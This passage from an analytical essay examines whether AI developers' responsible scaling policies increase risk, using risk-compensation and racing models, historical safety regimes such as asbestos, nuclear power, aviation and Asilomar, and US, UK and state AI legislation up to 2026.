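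Donnelly also describes research in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that required sacrifice led people to keep behaving well, though she says the conditions are not well understood. If this carries over to companies, a policy that requires little of staff is the greater concern, and one that has forced them to delay their work might strengthen their commitment to safety.

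I would give moral licensing little weight in the case against responsible scaling policies. The corrected effect is between zero and small, and the experiments tested individuals, whereas a decision to train a model involves many people over several months.

### A developer choosing how far to go

A simple model shows when risk compensation would matter. Suppose a developer chooses a level of capability, *c*. Each unit of capability brings a benefit *b*, so the total benefit is *bc*. The chance of a catastrophe is *rc*²/2, where *r* is the danger per unit, so doubling capability quadruples the chance. The developer loses *L* if a catastrophe happens, and therefore wants to maximize *bc* − *Lrc*²/2.

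The developer should keep adding capability until one more unit adds as much expected loss as benefit. The extra benefit is always *b* and the extra expected loss is *Lrc*, so the best choice is *c* = *b*/(*Lr*). Putting this into the formula for the chance of a catastrophe gives *b*²/(2*L*²*r*). Because *r* is in the denominator, lowering it makes each unit of capability safer but raises the overall chance of a catastrophe.

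With *b* = 1, *L* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the developer chooses a capability of 1 and runs a 5 per cent risk. If safeguards halve *r*, it chooses a capability of 2, and the risk rises to 10 per cent.

This result assumes that every unit of capability is worth as much as the one before. If the benefit is instead *b* times the logarithm of *c*, each further unit is worth less. Halving *r* then raises capability only to about 1.4, and the risk stays at 5 per cent. If the developer has only enough computing power for a capability of 1, it cannot raise capability, and the risk falls to 2.5 per cent.

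The developer might also be wrong about the safeguards. If it believes they have halved the danger when they have done nothing, it makes the same choice as it would if they had worked, but each unit of capability is as dangerous as before.

| How the developer benefits from capability | Risk before | Risk after safeguards halve the danger | Risk if the developer only believes they have |
|---|---|---|---|
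| Every unit is worth the same | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Each further unit is worth less (logarithm) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Computing power fixes capability | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

In this model, better safeguards reduce the total risk if the value of an extra unit of capability falls by more than half each time capability doubles, and increase it if that value falls by less than half. The boundary is a logarithmic value function, for which the value of an extra unit falls by exactly half. The boundary is the same whether danger grows with the square or the cube of capability.

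So which row describes AI developers depends partly on what limits them. If a company already trains the largest model its chips allow, better filters won't let it train a larger one, but it can still release the model to more people or let the model do more without supervision. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work over security, so computing power was not their only limit at those times, and better safeguards could have let them go further.

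The other consideration is how fast the value of extra capability falls as models improve. A developer might earn little more by improving a model that is already good enough for most customers. But much of the reward may come from being ahead of competitors, and that reward does not shrink just because every model has become better. Competition therefore makes the first row of the table more plausible.

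### What competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is random, up to a maximum of *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which is 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

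If none of the *n* teams knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, this gives 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, reduces the chance to zero for two teams, because neither is then willing to risk disaster.

The model contains no safeguard that makes a given system less dangerous, but one can easily be added by making the chance of disaster *r*(1 − *s*), where a safeguard lowers *r* from its original value of 1. For two teams with *μ* = *e* = 1, cutting *r* by a fifth raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 60 per cent, because both teams reduce their own precautions further. When *r* is cut by a third, they take no precautions at all and the chance reaches 67 per cent. Beyond that point, they have no precautions left to cut, so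 more protection lowers the chance of disaster. It falls back to 50 per cent when *r* is halved and to 25 per cent when *r* is cut by three quarters.

Safeguards that make recklessness less dangerous increase the temptation to skip caution, but research that lets teams be careful without losing as much speed reduces it. Halving the speed lost is equivalent to doubling *μ*, and lowers the chance of disaster for five teams from 80 to 60 per cent.

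Robert Trager and four co-authors found a similar pattern in their safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance. Companies use some of the extra safety to build more capable and riskier systems, and competition can erase the benefit. A net increase in risk is possible in the model but "highly unlikely" in practice, because it would require the breakthrough to work at every level of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins.

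Companies that care little about safety may already be building the most capable systems they can. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, and safety improvements always reduce risk there because the companies cannot respond by building more capable systems. But a small improvement might encourage a company that was holding back to take more risk. This result is uncomfortable for supporters of responsible scaling policies, which are meant to make companies hold back. The model does not account for safety research that raises the boundary, such as a technique for controlling AI systems that also makes them more useful.

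*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety improvement developers might offset by moving faster. It models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research that makes models more capable. At first, they choose 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan then made safety research 25 per cent more productive. The risk would have fallen to 63 per cent if the companies had kept their share at 50 per cent, but they raised it to 61 per cent, so the risk fell only to 66 per cent. For the larger improvements Gan tested, the companies offset between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

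This is partial compensation, much like the findings on cars, but the numbers are illustrative. Gan took the starting risk from a forecasters' scenario, set the strength of competition so that the companies would settle on 50 per cent, and did not let them change their safety effort in response to each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the leading company is above it. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If the danger is low, the companies can only race. If it is high, they can keep pace with the threshold, and racing at full speed is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

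Safeguards can make pacing either possible or impossible for these companies. Suppose that, in the model, the danger is the same at any height above the threshold, a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the companies' top speed. Pacing is then possible only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5, so a safeguard that lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.4 makes it impossible. If safety advances at 0.7 of top speed instead, the minimum falls to 0.3 and pacing becomes possible again. A filter that makes an overly advanced model less dangerous may therefore rule out pacing by lowering the disaster rate, while research that lets developers safely handle more capable models lowers the minimum rate at which pacing is possible.

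The two models also differ on the effects of openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling teams about each other's abilities raises the danger, since a team takes more risk when it knows a rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden abilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to how AI companies behave.

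*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that more competition among the businesses that use AI models generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. It assumes that these businesses bear some of the costs of unsafe models, so they will pay more for safer ones. The finding could well apply to everyday failures that cost customers money, but it is less likely to apply to a global catastrophe, after which no customer could demand compensation.

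In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. This supports the assumption that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but the evidence comes from a game rather than from AI companies.

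### Have developers behaved this way?

The models show what could happen, so the critics still need evidence from real companies. In 2023, Anthropic described safety work as a way of unlocking further scaling, which shows that it expected safeguards to let it go further. Safeguards had this effect in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Once the company met the new security standard, it resumed work that it had put on hold.

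Whether the safeguards increased total risk depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. If it would have kept Astra on hold indefinitely, the safeguards added some risk by allowing the release of a model that nobody was using. If it would have relaxed its rules after a few months and released Astra anyway, they made the release safer. The same uncertainty applies to every model that a company has released after adding protections. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by recording, before a safeguard is ready, whether it would release the model without that safeguard.

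OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring for Astra because the model behaved better in tests. This looks more like risk compensation, since OpenAI tolerated a decline in one protection after another had improved. Nobody has shown that the decline outweighed the improvement.

A safety policy could also increase risk by attracting talented people or money to a company, which can then build more powerful models sooner, even if its managers never change how much risk they accept. The claim that people chose careers because of Anthropic's commitment to pause is made without naming any of them, and the money Anthropic raised by going public does not show that anyone invested because of its safety policy. Better evidence would be an investor's own written reasons for buying, or a survey asking new employees whether they would have joined without the policy. Even if the policy did attract people, some of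 them might otherwise have worked for a less careful competitor.

### Making release possible is what a safeguard is for

Defenders can reply that a safeguard is supposed to let people do things that would otherwise be too dangerous. Better brakes let cars travel faster, and most people are glad of it even though the extra speed kills some people. An increase in total risk can be worthwhile if the added benefits outweigh the added risk.

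The toy model shows when this reply works. In the first row of the table, halving the danger raised the benefit from 1 to 2 and the developer's expected loss from 0.5 to 1, so the developer's net gain rose from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the public enjoys the whole benefit but would lose 15 units in a catastrophe, compared with the developer's 10. Its net gain also rises, from 0.25 to 0.5. If the public would lose 30 units, it was already losing 0.5 on balance before the safeguard, and it loses 1 afterwards.

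When every unit of capability is worth the same, an effective safeguard leaves the public better off only if the developer takes into account more than 20 units of the harm from a catastrophe, which is half the total. In the logarithmic case, the safeguard gives the public more benefit at the same risk, and when computing power determines capability, it gives the same benefit at a lower risk. The defenders' reply succeeds in the last two cases, however little of the harm the developer considers.

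AI developers probably take into account much less than half of the harm they risk causing. In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and none of them counts losses to anyone outside the industry. Staff at real companies may care about the public for moral reasons, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI often say they do. But if the value of extra capability falls slowly, their concern would have to outweigh a strong commercial incentive to ignore most of the harm.

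A law could offset some of this, depending on whom it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) found that weak rules that bind only the businesses adapting AI models can reduce safety, while stronger rules that also bind the models' original developers can improve both safety and performance. A company can also limit its own response by declaring how much total risk it will accept. If the developer in the first row had a firm limit of 5 per cent, halving the danger would let it raise capability only to about 1.4, and the risk would remain at 5 per cent.

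## Have earlier safety regimes helped dangerous technologies to expand?

Before AI, governments and scientists had to choose between halting a dangerous technology and letting it continue under safety rules. Asbestos, nuclear power, commercial aviation, nuclear testing and genetic engineering all continued under rules, with very different results. These five cases can show what is possible, but not how often safety rules help a dangerous technology grow.

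### Asbestos and "controlled use"

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and strengthens cement. Breathing in the fibres can cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest, usually decades later. *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006) dates conclusive proof of the link with lung cancer to the late 1950s and early 1960s. World production kept rising until about 1977, when it reached almost 4.8 million tonnes a year.

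In 1983 Iceland became the first country to ban all uses of asbestos, according to IISD's *Asbestos*. The industry argued instead for "controlled use", under which factories could keep using asbestos if they limited workers' exposure to the dust.

France chose controlled use of asbestos, and a 2005 inquiry by the French Senate describes how the policy survived. In 1982 the head of INRS, the national institute for workplace safety, brought manufacturers, scientists, civil servants and most of the trade unions together in an informal Permanent Committee on Asbestos. The committee formed just after a conference in Montreal heard evidence that legal dust limits did not protect workers from cancer. It worked from the offices of a public relations firm paid by the asbestos companies. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a ban in 1986, the committee's scientific group recommended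 attacking the proposal as pseudo-scientific and political, and the committee decided to send its response to four French ministers.

In 1992 the French government told a member of parliament that its policy was controlled use. It held up the committee's work as an example and saw no reason to change the policy. A similar government statement about AI would be strong evidence for the critics of responsible scaling policies.

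Martine Aubry, who had run the labour ministry's department for working conditions, told the senators that the committee played no part in drafting the rules. One of her former staff defended controlled use. He said it was the normal approach to substances that cause cancer at work, that substitutes could have unknown dangers, and that inspectors lose interest in a substance once it is banned. But when two members of parliament looked for labour inspectors' reports on one asbestos company's factory from 1975 to 1995, when asbestos was still allowed, they found none.

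A history by INRS describes 1975 to 1996 as a period of controlled and declining asbestos use in France, so the policy did not make consumption grow. The evidence fits the narrower claim that the committee kept asbestos in use for longer. A parliamentary question published by the French National Assembly quotes a finding that the committee played a significant part in delaying the ban. France banned asbestos in 1997, 14 years after Iceland.

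According to ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research body, asbestos killed more than 35,000 people in France between 1965 and the mid-1990s, and experts expected another 100,000 deaths by 2025. The cancers take so long to appear that most people who died before the mid-1990s had probably breathed in the fibres before the committee existed. Some of the later victims worked with asbestos while the committee was defending it, but nobody knows how many of them an earlier ban would have saved.

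Virta's figures show that about half of all asbestos produced between 1900 and 2003 came after 1976, more than a decade after the proof that asbestos causes lung cancer. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

Canada, a major exporter, challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. According to edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban*, a Canadian minister said controlled use achieved the same health objectives. *WTO Upholds French Ban on Chrysotile*, from the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, reports that the judges decided controlled use was not an effective alternative to a ban. The industry later promoted what it called a "responsible-use programme", a phrase quoted in *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America*. This wording closely resembles "responsible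 scaling", but the similarity is not evidence about AI.

### Nuclear power and the limit on liability

American asbestos consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 4,650 in 2003, largely because victims sued. Some experts quoted in *A Worn-Out Welcome* thought lawyers and insurers had done more to reduce asbestos use than regulators.

Congress had protected the nuclear industry from this kind of pressure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the total compensation for a reactor accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, so the limit would have covered about 8 per cent of the property damage alone.

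The limit helped the industry to expand, and the evidence for this is more direct than for most such claims. Manufacturers had told Congress that they would not build reactors without it. When opponents challenged the law in the 1970s, a federal court found a substantial likelihood that two plants in the Carolinas would not have been completed without it. The Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1978 while upholding the law.

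Safety regulation also helped nuclear power expand at first, because a government licence reassured investors and local people. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. As the rules became stricter, construction took longer, and the cost of a reactor rose several times over after inflation. Utilities had ordered about 250 reactors by 1978 but cancelled nearly half, including every one ordered after 1973. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to regulation, because electricity demand was also growing more slowly and interest rates were rising.

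The nuclear safety regime did protect people, at least in the United States. Investigators found no detectable effect on public health from the core damage at Three Mile Island, and regulators used what they learned to improve training and equipment. The later decline in reactor orders did some harm, since utilities burned coal in place of some of the cancelled reactors, and pollution from coal kills people every year.

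In 1976, opponents of nuclear power in California put a measure on the ballot that would have blocked new reactors and cut back existing ones unless the industry accepted full liability and satisfied the legislature about safety. Days before the vote, the state adopted milder laws, one of which barred new plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. Voters then rejected the measure by about two to one. The milder laws may have cost the campaigners votes, though nobody can show that they decided the result. But the federal government never approved a disposal method, so the waste law stopped new reactors in California for decades. A conditional rule can weaken support for a halt and still lead to one, provided that the industry cannot decide for itself that it has met the condition.

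### Commercial aviation

Nobody with much influence proposed abolishing commercial flight. In the 1920s American aircraft companies asked the federal government to regulate them, because they thought people would not fly in large numbers until flying was safer. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019.

Meanwhile, the risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. With 4.5 billion boardings a year, that is the difference between nearly 13,000 deaths and about 330. So regulation helped the industry to grow and also made it so much safer that total deaths probably fell.

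Regulators and airlines did ground individual types of aircraft. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near Italy and killed 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to fix every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, although the engineers had not found the actual cause. In April another Comet broke up and killed 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers then put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised the cabin until it split, which showed that the metal was failing from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

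Aviation regulators have also failed when they relied too much on a manufacturer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Boeing's 737 Max as an example of self-regulation giving way to competition, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. After a crash in October 2018, the regulators estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a change. A second crash in March 2019 brought the total deaths to 346, and regulators then grounded the 737 Max in the United States for 20 months.

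### The test ban that sent tests underground

In the 1950s, campaigners and several governments wanted to end all nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban but could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. In 1963, they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 528 atmospheric tests and 1,528 underground ones. About 460 of the atmospheric tests took place before the treaty. France and China, which had not signed it, carried out the other 70 or so, the last in 1980. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell by about 95 per cent by the end of the century.

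Countries set off fewer than 600 nuclear explosions before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and almost 1,500 afterwards, nearly all underground. Testing increased partly because President Kennedy's administration had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win the support of military leaders and the Senate for the treaty. The number of nuclear warheads in the world roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

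The treaty removed the harm that the public could see. Researchers had found that levels of radioactive strontium in the baby teeth of St. Louis children were 50 per cent higher in the 1960s than in the 1950s. In Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*, anti-nuclear campaigner Tilman Ruff said the study had helped push the United States into signing. Once tests moved underground, parents had less reason to protest, which may have made a complete ban harder to win.

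But the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also committed its members to keep seeking an end to all tests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests in 1974, and the United Nations adopted a complete ban in 1996. That ban has never formally entered into force, but only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. The partial ban was therefore a step towards a complete one, though the complete ban was adopted 33 years later.

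### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this work might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists to stop certain experiments. Many objected, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

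The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the research. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The scientists recommended restarting under guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger and deferred the riskiest experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and that companies followed them voluntarily. The institutes relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety grew, and by 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on the research.

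*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the Asilomar conference without any documented harm to public health. Defenders of responsible scaling policies can cite Asilomar as a conditional pause that worked. Researchers stopped before anyone was hurt, agreed on graded safeguards and loosened them when the danger proved smaller than they had feared.

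Critics can answer that the scientists kept control of their own field. Berg wrote that the participants had a stake in the research continuing and in not leaving others to set the rules, and he counted it a success that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation. The organisers kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and public interest groups took no part, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes. Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that outsiders could make such decisions when it imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

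Asilomar also differs from the AI policies in a way that supports the pause campaigners' argument. The biologists stopped first and then worked out the conditions for resuming, whereas the AI policies let developers continue until they reach a threshold. But the biologists stopped only some experiments, and only for a limited time.

We cannot tell from the record whether the guidelines would have protected anyone, because the hazard turned out to be close to nonexistent. Grace found that at least one safeguard was weaker than expected, since bacteria bred not to survive outside the laboratory were hardier than their creators believed.

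### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | When harm appeared | What people could learn from failures | Who set the limits | Whether stopping remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in France | Decades after exposure | Little until many workers were already ill | The government, with advice from an industry-backed committee | Yes, but buildings still contain asbestos |
| American nuclear power | Immediately for an accident, later for any cancers | A great deal, from an accident with no known deaths | A government agency, which also promoted the industry until 1974 | Yes, though at high cost once plants were built |
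| Aviation | Immediately | The cause of most crashes | Government agencies, with some work left to manufacturers | Yes, one type of aircraft at a time |
| Nuclear tests | Within a few years for fallout | How far fallout spread and who absorbed it | Governments, by treaty | Yes, if rivals also agreed |
| Recombinant DNA | No documented harm to the public | Little, since no disaster occurred | Scientists, then their main public funder | Yes, in a small field with few companies |

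Aviation is the clearest case of a technology that expanded while becoming safer. American nuclear power also became safer as it grew, but then its growth stalled. The policy of "controlled use" falsely reassured people that asbestos could be used safely. The partial nuclear test ban became a step towards a fuller ban. Recombinant DNA research expanded without harm, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the rules.

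Visible harm helps because people can tell when a rule is failing. A plane crash makes it obvious that something went wrong, whereas French officials could defend controlled use for years before the workers it had failed became ill. Visibility also affects which rules governments can enforce. In a September 2026 opinion article in The New Indian Express about Amodei's call to slow AI progress, Aditya Sinha wrote that the 1963 treaty "banned only what could be seen". He argued that a limit on how fast AI improves itself would face the same problem, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

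The ability to survive failures matters even more. The Comet crashes killed 56 people and taught engineers how to build safer jets. Grace uses a hypothetical example to show why people may not be able to learn this way from the worst dangers. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and new precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions halve the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, they only delay it by about a month.

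The cases also suggest that limits work better when the people who set them do not profit from the activity. Sinha raised this concern about the outside evaluators AI companies had agreed to admit. A bank's examiners work for its supervisor, he pointed out, but an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators. He thought legal liability was the right way to deal with harm AI does to outsiders, but noted that it applies only after the harm and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe.

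Competition makes it harder to stop developing a dangerous technology. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could settle newer disputes over biotechnology, partly because economic self-interest was involved. Homeland Security Newswire's article makes a similar point about AI, that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do.

It is unclear whether the scientists at Asilomar would have stopped for good if the danger had seemed greater, even with little money at stake. Grace thought they could have strengthened many of the precautions. But if the experiments had looked dangerous and the evidence had not been strong, she was not sure that concern for the public would have outweighed the scientists' wish to continue and their belief that nobody should restrict science.

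## Did responsible scaling displace a pause in government policy?

The British government took up responsible scaling almost as soon as Anthropic published its first policy. In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. "Responsible capability scaling" was first on her list of nine subjects. Anthropic answered in a letter of 5 October, later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). Six companies had published answers by 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Only Anthropic, however, had a full responsible scaling policy.

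The UK Government published a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day. Its advice was much like Anthropic's policy, and included preparing to pause training or reduce access if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Officials also wanted companies to tell governments when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. They stressed that they were not mandating any of this.

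The government had a commercial reason for its request. Donelan said that openness would increase public trust in AI models, "which in turn will drive uptake". A minister therefore wanted the policies to reassure people, which supports the critics' claim that they do. But people can trust an existing chatbot enough to use it without agreeing that companies should train a more dangerous one.

The UK Government presented voluntary measures as temporary. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomed them "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology developed.

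### What happened to the promise to stop

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, they promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This went further than the British suggestion to prepare for a pause. But each company would choose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

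Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that a journalist asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the commitments a historic first. This resembles the French government's defence of asbestos, because officials answered a question about binding rules by pointing to voluntary ones. However, the journalist did not ask about a pause.

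The events that followed in Britain fit the critics' account less well. Labour won power six weeks later after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and in November 2024 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would put the voluntary agreements into law. Ministers then delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration, a reason unrelated to the companies' policies.

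Governments had also agreed in Seoul to develop proposals on severe AI risks before the French summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They did not agree on common thresholds at that summit, held in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

In September 2025, California made the companies' practice a legal duty through SB 53. Its legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. He argued in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, which is similar to what critics say about responsible scaling policies. Newsom then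 appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law. Analysts for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The ten subjects the framework must cover include capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but not the conditions for a pause. Legislators wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", and that a law was necessary because not all of them reported enough.

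If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, SB 53 obliges it to keep that promise. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. By punishing companies for breaking their promises, the law may even encourage them to promise less.

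### How New York lost its bar on unsafe releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required developers to publish a safety protocol, but also said that a large developer "shall not deploy" a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order a developer to stop. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate also required an annual independent audit.

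Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to The American Prospect, people who had seen her proposed changes said she had crossed out the entire bill and substituted text much like California's. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It drops the ban on unsafe deployment and the power to seek a court order for breaches of these duties, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. The law does forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, but it has no similar ban for a model that is too dangerous.

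New York is the best documented case of a stricter rule being replaced by one based on the companies' own policies. Legislators in both New York and California described voluntary frameworks as industry best practice. If no company had published such a framework, California might not have had a law of this kind for Governor Hochul to borrow.

But the case has two weaknesses as evidence that the policies displaced a pause. The bar applied only to deployment, so a developer could have gone on training more powerful models. And the legislature passed it 21 months after Anthropic's first policy, so such policies had evidently not persuaded legislators that a bar was unnecessary.

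Hochul also wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This objection has some merit, because the bill did not say how large a risk was unreasonable. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that companies also lobbied against the act. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the move towards California's law because it would reduce the differences between states. Hochul might have weakened or vetoed the bill for these reasons even if no company had published a safety policy.

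The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to less than either state requires, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

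| Document | Publish a policy? | Follow it? | Stop under stated conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British guide, October 2023 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested: prepare to pause if agreed safeguards are missing at a threshold |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promised | Promised | Promised: no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's thresholds |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Required | Required | Required: no deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
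| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Required | Required | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Required | Required | No, except for failure to file a disclosure statement |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | Internal controls and an outside auditor promised | None reported |

American lawmakers adopted the policies without the conditional pause, whereas the European Union's code of practice kept a version of it.

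### Was there a pause to displace?

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to pause. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy nearly six months later, so governments' actions in between show how they reacted to the idea of a pause before such policies existed.

Governments showed little interest in a pause. A week after the March 2023 open letter calling for one, the British government published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. In May, at a US Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called for safeguards but rejected a halt because the rest of the world would not wait and America's adversaries were moving ahead. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises on testing and security from seven AI companies. These promises contained no thresholds, but they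 show that governments were already turning to voluntary measures. This early record is evidence against the claim that responsible scaling policies in particular kept a pause off the agenda, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of voluntary promises in general.

A pause did come up at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that participants in a first-day session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, thought suitable measures might include "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". They added that this would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round it.

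On the same day, Donelan chaired a session on what developers should do "to scale capability responsibly". Her group recorded a continuing debate about how far companies should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. It concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace regulation.

The session titles support the critics to some extent, because one was about how to scale responsibly and none was about whether to stop. But Britain published these summaries as the summit's host, not as its own policy, and the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed did not mention a pause. A pause appeared in an official document as one tentative option, but no government had drafted a plan for one that the company policies could have replaced.

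Later proposals for a halt made no more progress than earlier ones. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement named a condition for resuming, as Hubinger had demanded of campaigners, but no government adopted the ban. In December Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres for AI, which would have slowed scaling by limiting the supply of computing power.

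In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for years. Senators were evidently willing to defend the states' right to pass laws like California's, but the vote doesn't show that they supported a halt to AI development.

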